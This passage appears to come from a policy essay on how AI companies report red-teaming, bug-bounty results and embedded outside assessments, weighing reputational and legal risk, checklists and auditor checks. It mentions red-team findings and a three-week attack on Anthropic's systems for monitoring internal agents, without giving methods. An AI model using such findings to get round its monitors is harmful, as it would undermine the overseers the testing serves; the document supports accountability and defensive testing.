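Companies have reason to fear publishing a full report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessments may uncover improprieties that damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal action. A company can also look worse for being open. Critics could write about Anthropic's nine near misses, but they had no such material from OpenAI's biology bounty. If readers judge a published near miss more harshly than silence, other companies will learn not to publish theirs.

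A common checklist would reduce this penalty, because readers could see which items a less forthcoming company had left blank. A company could also promise in the rules of a bounty to publish the totals by a fixed date, whatever the outcome. The company would then find it harder to drop the report after a bad result, and readers would have more reason to believe a good one.

Writing the report need not take much work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. A bounty platform already records the number of reports, duplicates and rejections. Hours spent are harder to estimate, as Anthropic's calculations from its usage logs showed. A small company could start by reporting the system tested, the scope, the attempts, the successes and the state of the fixes, and mark the rest as unknown.

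Legal risk is harder to remove, because a detailed account of a serious flaw could become evidence in a lawsuit, particularly if the company knew about the flaw for months. The riskiest details to disclose are the severity of flaws, rejected reports and the dates of fixes. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. Companies should also be able to correct factual errors before publication, and their objections should be on record so that readers can see what changed.

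Some companies might still cancel tests, and nobody seems to have measured how many. But a confidential test mainly benefits the company that runs it, which can fix what it finds. Such tests are worth having, but a company that cites one to the public as evidence of safety should publish enough for outsiders to judge the result.

### Complete reports of poor tests

McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed. They want to give outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. The checklist has the same limit, since a company could fill in all twelve items for a one-day contest in which three students attacked an obsolete model.

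Even so, readers would often see the problem from the details. If Larkspur, the invented company with the 400-person contest, had to list its rejected reports, readers would learn that two people had found a way to reach other customers' files.

A completed form helps less when the organiser tests the wrong thing and nobody notices. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole company by one part of it an abstraction error. One of their examples is a company with a well-protected public product but exposed internal systems. Six months later, OpenAI's package server was such an exposed system, and readers of an accurate report on any of the outside tests of OpenAI's products would have had no warning about it.

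Outside readers also cannot check whether the version tested is the one customers use, whether the graders followed the success rule, or whether a fix works. Brundage and colleagues propose that level 2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and look for statistical signs that the tested and public models are the same. For a bounty, an auditor could regrade a random sample of rejected reports and retry the successful attacks after the fix.

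Brundage and colleagues warn that companies may learn to satisfy a checklist without reducing the risk. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers, rather than how a developer created a test. A checklist for bounties could ask how many participants had broken a similar system before, since a high number of sign-ups is easy to achieve and means little.

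An embedded assessment can go further, because the evaluator can look for weaknesses the company didn't think to include. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a published reply from the developer on which recommendations it will adopt. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Those evaluators' reports will need the same checklist, because an embedded assessment can also be limited in scope, as METR's was.
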